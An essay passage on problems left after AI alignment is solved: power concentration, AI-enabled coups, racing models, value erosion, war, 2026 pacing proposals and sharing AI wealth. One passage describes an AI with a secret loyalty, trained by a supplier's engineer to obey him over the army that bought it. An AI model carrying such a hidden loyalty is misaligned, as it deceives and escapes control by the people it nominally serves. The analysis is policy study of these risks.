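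Shah concluded that the argument should mainly make people more worried about stable authoritarian governments. This seems right, because a company trying to absorb a whole economy would need the state's permission, whereas a state could use force. Shah thought the dangerous case was a government that gained power while its people lost effective control of it, for instance because AI-made propaganda won it every election however badly it governed.

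The argument also doesn't show that one country would rule the rest. If several countries have similar AI, all of them can centralise. The result may be several enormous rival organisations, each controlled by a handful of people, and most of the world's population would have no say in any of them.

### One system, several, or one each

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, set out the problem more generally in a comment on Critch's 2020 essay. She distinguished "atomic" alignment, which is between one AI and one user, from "social" alignment, which is between all AI systems together and society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a similar distinction between direct and social goals for AI systems. Kosoy described three possible outcomes:

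- In outcome A, AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to align it with anyone. The future contains virtually nothing of value.
- In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not. A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or rival factions go to war.
- In outcome C, both keep up, and AI benefits everyone.

Outcome B is the concentration of power that could remain a problem after alignment is solved. Kosoy thought it was arguably better than outcome A but could imagine worse versions. A cruel government with obedient machines could keep its victims alive for a very long time, whereas a world without people would have no victims.

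She thought the best way to avoid outcome B depended on how much more capable an AI becomes when its builders spend more on it.

| How capability responds to investment | Who ends up with the power | What it would take to reach outcome C |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme investment produces an extremely powerful AI, and moderate investment produces nothing comparable | Whoever controls the single dominant system | A system that is democratic by design, or very reliable control over who can use it |
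| Several builders can produce powerful AIs, but there are far fewer of these than people | Companies and governments, because they have the capital | Regulation that forces wide access to AI |
| Extra investment adds little | Ordinary people, whose personal AIs together match or exceed those of companies and governments | AIs that are good at solving coordination problems with one another |

The middle case is perhaps the most troubling, since no one has to do anything unusual to bring about outcome B. Kosoy expected a free market to lead to it, with companies and governments using their money to buy more AI and the AI to gain more power, until everyone else became irrelevant.

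She compared enforced access with the state's monopoly on violence to show that it was not as extreme as it sounds. If AI became the only weapon that mattered, upholding the law would require controlling AI. But people tolerate the state's monopoly because courts, elections and reluctant soldiers restrain the state, and Dafoe feared that AI would weaken these restraints. Regulation would prevent outcome B only if the regulator remained under public control.

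Another commenter asked why outcome B should follow from a failure of social alignment. If a method can align an AI with one person, presumably a company could use it to serve its shareholders and an elected government could use it to serve its citizens. This is a good objection to the idea that aligned AI must favour individuals over institutions. It is weaker if the AI obeys whoever runs the institution, because a president can then use the government's AI against the citizens it is supposed to serve.

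Kosoy preferred AI that collects everyone's wishes and combines them in a reasonable way. She acknowledged that this would require better theory, protection against manipulation and politicians willing to adopt it. The other commenter thought such a procedure was unlikely to replace the state and probably shouldn't.

There is some reason to expect rising returns. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of its model and also use the extra power to train a better one. If prices stay the same, the value of the developer's output more than doubles. This favours large developers, but much less than in Kosoy's first case, in which a moderately funded rival gets nothing comparable. A developer with half the computing power would have less than half the output, but that could still be a lot.

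### Would citizens get the same help?

Critch expected aligned AI to spread widely, because companies would sell it to as many users as they could. He worried mainly about what all those users and systems might do together. If he was right about the market, a would-be dictator would face a population with capable AI of its own. This is the most natural reply to the fear that a few people will control everything.

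Dafoe described several ways AI could strengthen citizens. A personal AI adviser could help people follow politics with little effort. Translation software could let people organise across languages, and other software could find supporters of a neglected cause who don't know of one another. In his example, an American who wants to vote for a third party but doesn't want to waste the vote could use software to promise to vote for it only if 40 per cent of the electorate made the same promise. AI could also help the public watch the authorities.

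Dafoe feared that AI advisers would come late because he thought they might need AI close to human level, while governments could use much simpler systems for surveillance. He was too pessimistic, because anyone with an internet connection can now ask a chatbot to explain a bill or draft a letter to a politician. But such a letter is useful mainly where politicians have reason to read it.

Some kinds of surveillance might do less harm to freedom than others. Dafoe cited work by Ben Garfinkel, then his colleague at Oxford, on cryptography that lets a computer analyse data it can't read. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets software search encrypted records for evidence of a crime and produce an encrypted answer. The police could learn that one record matched without seeing anyone else's. This would weaken the usual excuse for mass surveillance, that catching criminals requires looking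 at everybody's messages.

However, a government that wants to read everybody's messages has no reason to adopt such a system. Garfinkel's technology would help a country that already restrains its police to keep doing so, but it would do much less for people whose government has removed those restraints.

Selling AI widely also doesn't spread control of it, because a developer can close its customers' accounts. In a struggle for power, citizens might lose their AI advisers when they most needed them, and the developer might have a stronger model that it had never sold. If the developer published the model's weights, citizens could run copies that nobody else could switch off, but so could the terrorists and fraudsters whom refusal training is meant to stop.

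Even free elections might not protect an ordinary voter's influence. Bostrom and colleagues considered a future in which some digital minds could vote. A digital mind can be copied, and its copies may vote as it does, so anyone able to pay for enough copies could outvote the human electorate. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons or accept that money buys votes. Solving alignment would not remove this problem, and copies that reliably shared the original's opinions would make it worse.

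### Taking power from inside

Seizing power illegally is harder than keeping it, because the plotters start with few helpers and must hide their plan from everyone who might stop them. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described "AI-enabled coups", in which a small group uses AI to overcome these difficulties.

Bostrom described one of the advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which a reader quoted in a comment on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. An AI project whose parts are all perfectly loyal has no disgruntled employees whom a rival could hire away or bribe into becoming informants, so it could pursue a hidden goal for a long time. Bostrom was writing about an AI expanding its own capabilities, but a politician or chief executive with a staff of aligned AIs would have the same advantage, because they would need to recruit hardly anyone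 who might betray them.

A related danger is a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve an institution but serves someone else. Suppose an army buys an AI system to run its drones, and an engineer at the supplier has trained it to obey him in an emergency. The system would be aligned with the engineer but not with the army. Better methods for giving an AI the purposes its trainer chooses would make the engineer's work easier, while better methods for discovering those purposes would help the army if it was allowed to use them on the finished system. Solving alignment would therefore help here only if the solution included a way for outsiders to check an AI's purposes.

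Concentrated power is a particularly solid example of a problem that would remain after alignment, because even people who are optimistic about alignment and its general effects on society can agree that it is one. *Gradual disempowerment* argues that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. In a comment on the paper, one reader doubted that this would happen if designers could align each system with their intentions at little extra cost. The same reader still worried that AI would let some humans gain far more power than others, even with no serious alignment problems.

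### Rules for whoever is in charge

The most direct remedy is for a developer to promise not to let anyone use its AI in this way. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

The clause treats concentrated power as a harm in itself, separate from accidents. But the Charter doesn't explain when a concentration of power is undue, or name anyone outside the company who could decide. It also commits the company to stay at the cutting edge of AI. A developer that succeeds will have the kind of power the clause is about, even if it never lets anyone else use it.

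BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reported that OpenAI returned to the subject on 26 April 2026, when it published five principles. In them, the company warned that a small group of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and promised wide access to prevent this. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* judged the new commitments vaguer. The Charter had mostly bound OpenAI itself, while the new document made suggestions for the whole industry, such as making decisions about AI democratically rather than leaving them to a few laboratories. Wide access is a reasonable answer to Kosoy's middle case, but it leaves the provider in control of the system everyone uses.

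A promise is more reliable if somebody can enforce it. OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025, and its business is now a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit, which is meant to keep the business faithful to its mission. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. This gives the nonprofit real power over the people at the top, but whether it would restrain them in a crisis depends on how independent its board is and whether the board's members find out what is happening in time.

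In 2020 Dafoe called this kind of problem constitution design, meaning how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share what it produces. He placed the problem after the challenge of building the system safely, so he clearly thought that a safe superintelligence would still need a constitution. The constitution would have to settle who may give the AI orders, which orders it should refuse, and who can change the rules or dismiss the people in charge. Rules about refusing orders could restore something like the reluctant soldier, if they stopped the AI from helping its own developer overthrow a government. But the developer controls the training, so people outside the company would need some way to confirm that the AI would really refuse.

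In his agenda, Dafoe recommends learning from the methods countries use to protect themselves from dictators and oppressive majorities, including regular elections, independent courts, protected rights and the division of power between different bodies. He calls the application of political science to AI governance neglected, and admits that the part of his agenda on ideal institutions is the least developed.

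Bostrom and colleagues asked how the arrival of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people with many different political ideals, rather than defending one ideal. They distinguished "concentration", in which fewer people hold wealth and power, from "permutation", in which different people hold them, so that a person's position today is a poor guide to their position later. They argued that each was more likely to reach an extreme during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, but did not claim that either was likely.

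"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" proposes a criterion of "continuity", which asks policymakers to keep order and to prevent power from becoming more concentrated, or changing hands more, than necessary. People have a selfish reason to support this while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The paper observes that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. On this reasoning, companies and states that are unsure of winning should agree now to guarantee everyone some rights. The agreement will be harder to reach once one of them is clearly ahead, and a leader who has already won may see no reason to keep it.

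Another of their criteria, "conditional stabilization", could instead favor concentrating power. It means that if the world is heading for a catastrophe because nobody can coordinate, somebody should be able to take drastic measures in time. This might require intensive global surveillance, or a single authority that no one can challenge. They even suggested that it might be better to choose a path on which one actor gains a decisive advantage to use if necessary, although the same advantage would be very useful to a tyrant.

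Bostrom and colleagues didn't resolve this conflict, and Dafoe also recognises a tension between security and autonomy in his agenda. How someone resolves it should depend on which danger they think is larger. A person who expects cheap weapons of mass destruction has reason to accept a strong central authority, despite the risk of abuse. A person who finds robust totalitarianism more likely should want several centres of power and accept some risk that they will fail to cooperate.

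Measures that counter concentrated power without creating a new authority are attractive for this reason. Hadshar is unsure what should come first, but leans towards giving the public AI tools for checking facts and forecasting, and giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists the same access to the best models as the executive. She also favours wider access to computing power, and more openness about what AI companies and governments can do and what deals they make with each other. She considers checks for secret loyalties useful but narrower. They could also backfire, because stopping one group from seizing power may improve another's chances.

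## Does the race to deploy AI remain a danger once alignment is solved?

Anyone who fears that a rival will control powerful AI has a reason to build it first. Between 2018 and 2020, warnings about the resulting race often conflated the claim that hurried developers will skip alignment work with the claim that racing does harm even when every system does what its operator wants. Once every developer uses a working alignment method, only the second claim is still a reason to worry about racing.

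Dafoe uses "technology race" to mean a competition in which being ahead of the others brings large gains. Competitors therefore have reason, he says, to sacrifice safety, transparency, accountability and democracy for speed. Solving alignment would protect only some of these.

### Two teams in a hurry

The best-known argument about cutting corners on safety is the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

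A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both at safety level s, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above one half. Both teams end up at a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

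Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, but its expected payoff has fallen from a half to a quarter.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks to compensate, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. The average gap between two capabilities picked at random from 0 to 1 is one third, so the winner's average safety level is one third and the chance of disaster is again two thirds.

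Putting other numbers into the formulas shows how much each assumption matters:

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

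Adding teams usually increases the danger. But when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, more teams make it more likely that the winner will be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model choose only once and know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers may cut safety work without realising how much danger they have added, which would make the real risk higher than in the model. But they may also have longer to notice what their rivals are doing and agree to stop, which would lower the risk.

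The model assumes that taking precautions slows a team down. To vary how much, let the winner be the team with the highest c − ks, where k is the alignment tax, or how much each unit of safety slows a team. Halving k has the same effect as doubling µ, so the last row of the table also gives the risk when safety slows teams half as much. If k is zero, no team gains anything by skimping on safety, so every team takes full precautions, however many rivals it has and however much it hates them, and the risk of disaster is zero.

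But enmity between the teams would remain even if safety required no sacrifice. When enmity (e) is 1, the losing team still regards the winner's success as no better than a disaster. The model does not cover what the winner does after that.

### What safety might cost

In 2018 it was an open question how close the cost of safety is to zero, and Dafoe grouped the views he had come across. People who think safety is easy expect it to cost 1 to 10 per cent as much as developing the system. The middle view is 10 to 100 per cent. The pessimists expect more than 100 per cent, perhaps much more, and compare the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. A fourth group says that nobody knows.

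If safety's only drawback is delay and the project would otherwise take a year, easy safety adds between four days and five weeks, safety in the middle band adds between five weeks and a year, and hard safety adds more than a year. A developer with a three-month lead could add easy safety and stay ahead, but it could add safety in the middle band only if the delay were less than three months.

Dafoe divided the middle view further, since people who agree on how much must be given up for safety may disagree about whether developers will give it up. Companies may already have good reason to build safe systems, as bridge builders do, or they may have it once a few accidents have led to lawsuits and regulation. Incentives may never be quite right, but humanity may muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. Or developers may neglect safety because they want profit or power, or because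 they are overconfident. Dafoe thought this last outcome most likely if reckless development caused no recoverable accidents to serve as a warning, and if most of the safety benefit came from patient work on a nearly finished system, when a racing developer has the least patience.

In 2020 he added that easing the race and improving safety research can substitute for each other, since progress on either leaves less for the other to do. The model supports this because halving enmity and halving what teams must give up for safety reduce the risk equally when no team knows any team's capability and when every team knows all of them. Halving what teams give up for safety helps more only when each team knows just its own capability, cutting the risk to 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for halving enmity.

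This gives someone who worries only about misaligned AI a good reason to care about races, but it doesn't support the claim that races would still be dangerous once alignment is solved. If anything, it suggests that a complete technical solution could make a political one unnecessary, at least for this danger.

### Giving things up to stay ahead

Competitors can also sacrifice values other than safety, which Dafoe calls "value erosion". He imagines each competitor repeatedly facing a steep trade-off between what it ultimately cares about and what would bring it more power and wealth. A competitor that keeps choosing what it cares about loses ground to those that don't.

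Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and each has AI that does exactly what its government wants. The first spends generously on health, parks and pensions, and its economy grows at 3 per cent a year. The second puts more of its money into computing power and grows at 4 per cent. After about 70 years, the second economy is twice as large as the first. If AI made both grow ten times as fast, at 30 and 40 per cent, that gap would open in a little over nine years. The first government might ask its AI what to do about falling behind, receive honest advice to cut pensions, and take it. The people of both countries may then end up with less of what they wanted, even though both AIs did as they were told.

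Dafoe thought global economic competition was already eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. He feared that in the long run the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that survived would be the ones that had given up the most, and that their values would be locked in. The sacrifices could include human influence, if people who insist on making their own decisions are slower than people who delegate them to AI.

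Competition often gives people more of what they value. Carmakers, for example, advertise safety because customers will pay for it. An obvious objection is therefore that competition does damage only when it harms third parties, as pollution does, and that the remedy is to make the polluter pay. Dafoe answered that a race inherently causes this kind of harm, because anything that improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces everyone else's. Competitors therefore spend too much on winning even if each bears all its own expenses. He compared it to an auction in which everybody pays their bid, including the losers. Two people bidding for a £100 prize can easily spend £100 between them, leaving them no better off as a group.

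Competitive pressure is greatest when rivals are evenly matched, because a little extra effort may decide the result. It almost disappears when one is so far ahead that nothing the others do makes a difference. A dominant power could therefore prevent value erosion, but only by creating the concentration of power that Dafoe also feared. An agreement among the competitors would be better if they could enforce it.

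Alignment does not reduce the pressure to compete, since an aligned AI helps its operator compete as hard as the operator wishes. But value erosion is the vaguest of Dafoe's four catastrophes. He gave little more than a definition, and didn't show that the trade-offs would remain severe in a much wealthier world. Shah's question to Wei Dai about what countries compete over is a problem for Dafoe too. The generous country in the example is still growing at 3 per cent, or 30, and its people may not mind being second, though they have to mind if the larger country can threaten them.

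### War between countries whose machines obey

Dafoe saw several ways in which advanced AI could lead to war between great powers, and a shift in power is perhaps the simplest. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today they are evenly matched, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. But next year one of them will finish an AI system that raises its chance of victory to 80 per cent. It could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would accept no settlement below 70, which would leave its rival at most 30. The rival does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40.

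Both countries would prefer a deal. If the rising country could commit to taking 55 and leaving 45, each would get more than the 40 it can expect from war. But it can't, because next year it will be strong enough to break its promise. Aligned AI doesn't solve this problem. An honest AI advising the declining country might well recommend attacking before the other side's system is ready, and the rising country's AI would serve its government faithfully even if that government broke its promise.

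AI could also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Nuclear powers deter one another because each expects to have weapons left to retaliate with after an attack. If AI became very good at finding submarines and mobile launchers in satellite images and data from undersea sensors, a state might hope to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once. The enemy, fearing this, would have reason to launch early in a crisis. This could happen even if both sides' AI worked correctly, and the danger would grow as the AI improved.

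The third danger in Dafoe's account is that a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage it. This happened on a small scale in the US stock market in 2010, when automated trading systems made about 20,000 erroneous trades and share values suddenly fell by around a trillion dollars. Automatic safety mechanisms stopped the fall before people could intervene, but two hostile armies have no authority above them, like a stock exchange, that could suspend the fighting.

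Alignment would reduce the risk of escalation somewhat by ruling out weapons that fire against orders, which are misaligned on any definition. But a general may order a system to return fire within seconds because waiting for a human decision would lose the battle, and the enemy's general may do the same. The two systems could then turn a mistake into a war while each followed a sensible order. Commanders might also hand over more decisions to weapons they could trust.

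Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe called dangers like these structural risks, meaning harms that arise from the incentives and institutions around AI and cannot be traced to one accident or one wrongdoer. Dafoe compared them to the effects of the combustion engine, which helped bring about urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without any one person having been careless or wicked.

These arguments apply general ideas about war to a technology that nobody has yet used in a war between great powers, so they give much better support for the possibility of such a war than for any particular estimate of its likelihood. They also do not rule out that AI could make peace easier. Dafoe noted that very effective surveillance might let states check whether others were keeping an agreement about AI. That would help solve the problem of broken promises, provided the states wanted an agreement.

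### Could the competitors agree to be careful?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, considered this question for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They defined a responsible developer as one that not only aligns its systems but also protects them against misuse and looks into their effects on society. This additional work would still cost money if alignment were free. A company that refuses to build a lucrative face-recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties loses the revenue even if the system would work perfectly.

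A company cooperates, in their sense, if it keeps up an acceptable level of this work while others do too. It can go on competing in every other respect. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

1. High trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
2. Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
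4. Low advantage: a company that exploits the others' cooperation does not gain much.
5. Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Some invented payoffs show how the conditions work together. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 5. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers punish a company that is visibly less careful than its rival, reducing its payoff from 5 to 3. If p is the probability that the other company will be careful, being careful brings 4p on average and being careless brings 3p + (1 − p). Being careful is now the better choice if p is more than one half. If loyal customers also raise the payoff for being the only careful company from 0 to 0.5, the necessary level of trust drops to one third.

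Askell and colleagues raised several doubts about their own argument. Being first may not be much of an advantage, because companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They cited work arguing that latecomers often do better, and described their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. The race may also have no end, which would help because companies that compete repeatedly can build reputations and punish rivals that cheat.

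They also asked why drug companies, which badly want to be first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They thought these forces were weaker for AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. This argument depends on how well AI is regulated rather than on AI itself, so it could become out of date.

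Promises between companies seem to work better when a third party can enforce them. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties. They also cited OpenAI's promise that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, so the promise is least likely to cover a rival that OpenAI distrusts, which is when it would be most useful.

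Amodei has proposed a different way out, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the five conditions, competition for staff means that a company loses less by being careful alone. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds everyone up.

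Askell and colleagues thought openness would help, because a company that shows what it is doing is easier to trust. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, races become more dangerous when there is more information about how capable each team is. The two claims are compatible, because trust depends on knowing how each team behaves. An inspector who could confirm that a laboratory was taking its precautions, without revealing how far its research had got, would provide the useful information but not the harmful kind.

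Solving alignment might make some kinds of cooperation harder, because it would remove an unusually large danger that all sides share. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten every company and every country, including the one that built it. Dafoe listed conditions under which states might cooperate over AI and thought that most of them looked unfavourable, because compliance would be hard to define and verify, and a state could lose a great deal if its rivals cheated. His main hope was that all sides would come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence. Once a government knew that AI systems would obey, it might reasonably conclude that a rival government was the main remaining threat.

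### Slowing down in 2026

The companies now say openly that they would like to escape the race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

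Anthropic's decision in November to put off training its next model was a small test of whether a company can delay by itself. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant partly to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Much the same is true in the racing model, where a leader that knows its rivals' strength can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a lead of a few months leaves little room for care.

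Anthropic's six-week delay would probably have a tiny effect on the race as a whole. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is little time for better safety research, though the six weeks may still make Anthropic's own model safer.

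Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities until 14 days after training it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei would like companies to adopt would delay it by about four months. The delays are modest because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

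In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it had to choose between ten equally likely options. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

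Askell and colleagues saw one weakness in their own analysis in that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A published number provides one, but it also lets every competitor see how far along the others are. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its figures for this reason. In the racing model, this knowledge is harmful if the teams keep racing, so publishing the figures is a bet that it will help them stop.

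Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that a limit could be based on perplexity alone. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thought such a limit would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

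Ivanov gave a rough estimate of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He found that, among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity had risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which he thought far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be a much greater slowdown than any company has undertaken alone.

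Nearly all of this is about gaining time to make AI safe. Kaplan's reason for avoiding unsupervised self-improvement by AI is uncertainty about alignment, and Lifland wants many years of slowdown because he doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two. If alignment were solved, most of their case for slowing down would disappear, though model weights would still need to be protected from theft.

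One of the main reasons for not slowing down, the fear that a rival state would get ahead, would also remain after alignment is solved. Amodei rejects a pause partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland would pause at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China's government was determined to race, he would also want the United States to continue, though as slowly as it could without losing. Neither argument depends on China's AI disobeying its government, and an American official who expected it to obey might want to go faster.

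## Who would receive the wealth that aligned AI produces?

One reason to race is that the winner may become extraordinarily rich. Dafoe thought AI was very likely to increase inequality between people, and probably between countries too. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because an aligned AI does the work its controller gives it, and the income goes to the AI's owners unless somebody arranges otherwise. Customers also gain if competition forces prices down, but people who lose their wages may not be able to buy much.

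### Wages, shares and borders

Labour's share of national income was already falling in 2018, and Dafoe expected it to keep shrinking if AI reached human level. Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines, and few people own much capital.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 150, but it replaces so many people that total wages fall to 30 and owners receive 120. The country produces 50% more, but people who live on wages alone have lost half their income on average.

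AI can also raise wages by making workers more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) expected this for some jobs, but thought that on the whole AI was more likely to replace workers than to help them. Solving alignment might strengthen this tendency, since companies would need fewer people to check an AI they could trust.

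The owners' share may go to a few companies. A large AI company has the usual advantages of size, and its customers also provide data that improves its service, which attracts more customers. Dafoe feared an international oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value. Such concentration is less certain than the fall in labour's share, because each industry might have its own dominant firm if AI trained for one industry turns out to be of little use in another.

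Countries without such firms would receive little of the profit. Poor countries have often developed by offering manufacturers cheap labour, and they might lose that option too, because manufacturers would have less reason to come if machines were cheaper.

### Could everyone be better off?

Korinek and Stiglitz asked when a new technology can leave nobody worse off, and distinguished four cases.

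In the first case, everyone can buy insurance before they know whether they will be a worker or an innovator. The people who gained would then pay those whose skills lost their value, under contracts both had wanted. Korinek and Stiglitz used this case to argue that compensating workers does not interfere with the free market, because a perfect market would already have compensated them. In practice, nobody can buy such insurance, because workers or their ancestors would have needed to buy it before AI looked likely, and it is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented.

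In the second case, there is no insurance, but the government can move money between groups at no cost. In the example above, the owners could hand over 40 of their 120. The workers would then have 70 and the owners 80, so both would be better off than before. But the owners might not do this, and if they don't, workers have good reason to oppose the technology.

In the third case, redistribution is costly, because taxes discourage useful activity and administration costs money. The owners gained 80 and the workers lost 30, so the owners can fully compensate the workers only if at least 37.5 per cent of what the owners give up reaches the workers.

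In the fourth case, markets work so badly that the technology reduces what is possible for everyone. Better farming methods in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made crops so cheap that farmers' incomes collapsed. Many farmers couldn't afford to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too.

Korinek and Stiglitz could not rule out the third and fourth cases for AI, but thought it likely that suitable laws and institutions could make everyone better off. Very capable AI would make this easier. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and wages fell from 60 to nothing, the owners would gain 960 and the workers would lose 60. The owners' gains could compensate the workers even if nine tenths of the money were lost in the transfer. A government could also avoid much of that loss by taxing things in fixed supply, such as land, because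 the tax wouldn't reduce the amount available. The difficulty would be getting the owners to agree, or making them pay if they didn't.

### A promise made before anyone has won

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed asking the future owners to promise to share the wealth while they still had little to lose. Dafoe was one of the six researchers, and OpenAI was among their funders. An AI company that adopted the Clause would bind itself to give away part of its profits if they ever became a windfall, defined as a noticeable share of world output, roughly 1 per cent. The promise resembles the insurance that nobody can buy, because companies would make it before knowing which of them would win.

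The Clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, an organisation that would spend the money for the benefit of humanity. Directors of an American company must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for giving away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that courts should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compared it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when an investor or buyer could have valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for 2005 if anyone had known. They thought the Clause should survive such a challenge, but accepted that courts might depart from precedent because the contract was so unusual.

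The amount due would rise in brackets, like an income tax. The rates below are illustrative ones from O'Keefe and colleagues, applied to a firm whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output.

| Part of the firm's annual profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Amount due, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| The first 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% of 0.9% | 0.009% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% of the remaining 1% | 0.2% |
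| Above 10% | 50% | Does not apply |
| Total | | 0.209% |

If world output were $100 trillion, the firm would earn $2 trillion, donate $209 billion, or about 10 per cent of its profits, and keep the rest, before tax. Shared equally among eight billion people, the donation would come to about $26 each. It could pay for a great deal of medicine in poor countries, but it could not replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs unless profits were far larger or many firms had signed the Clause.

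Obligations this large were a remote prospect when the researchers wrote. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output, and they thought only Saudi Aramco had passed 0.1 per cent.

### Why would a company sign?

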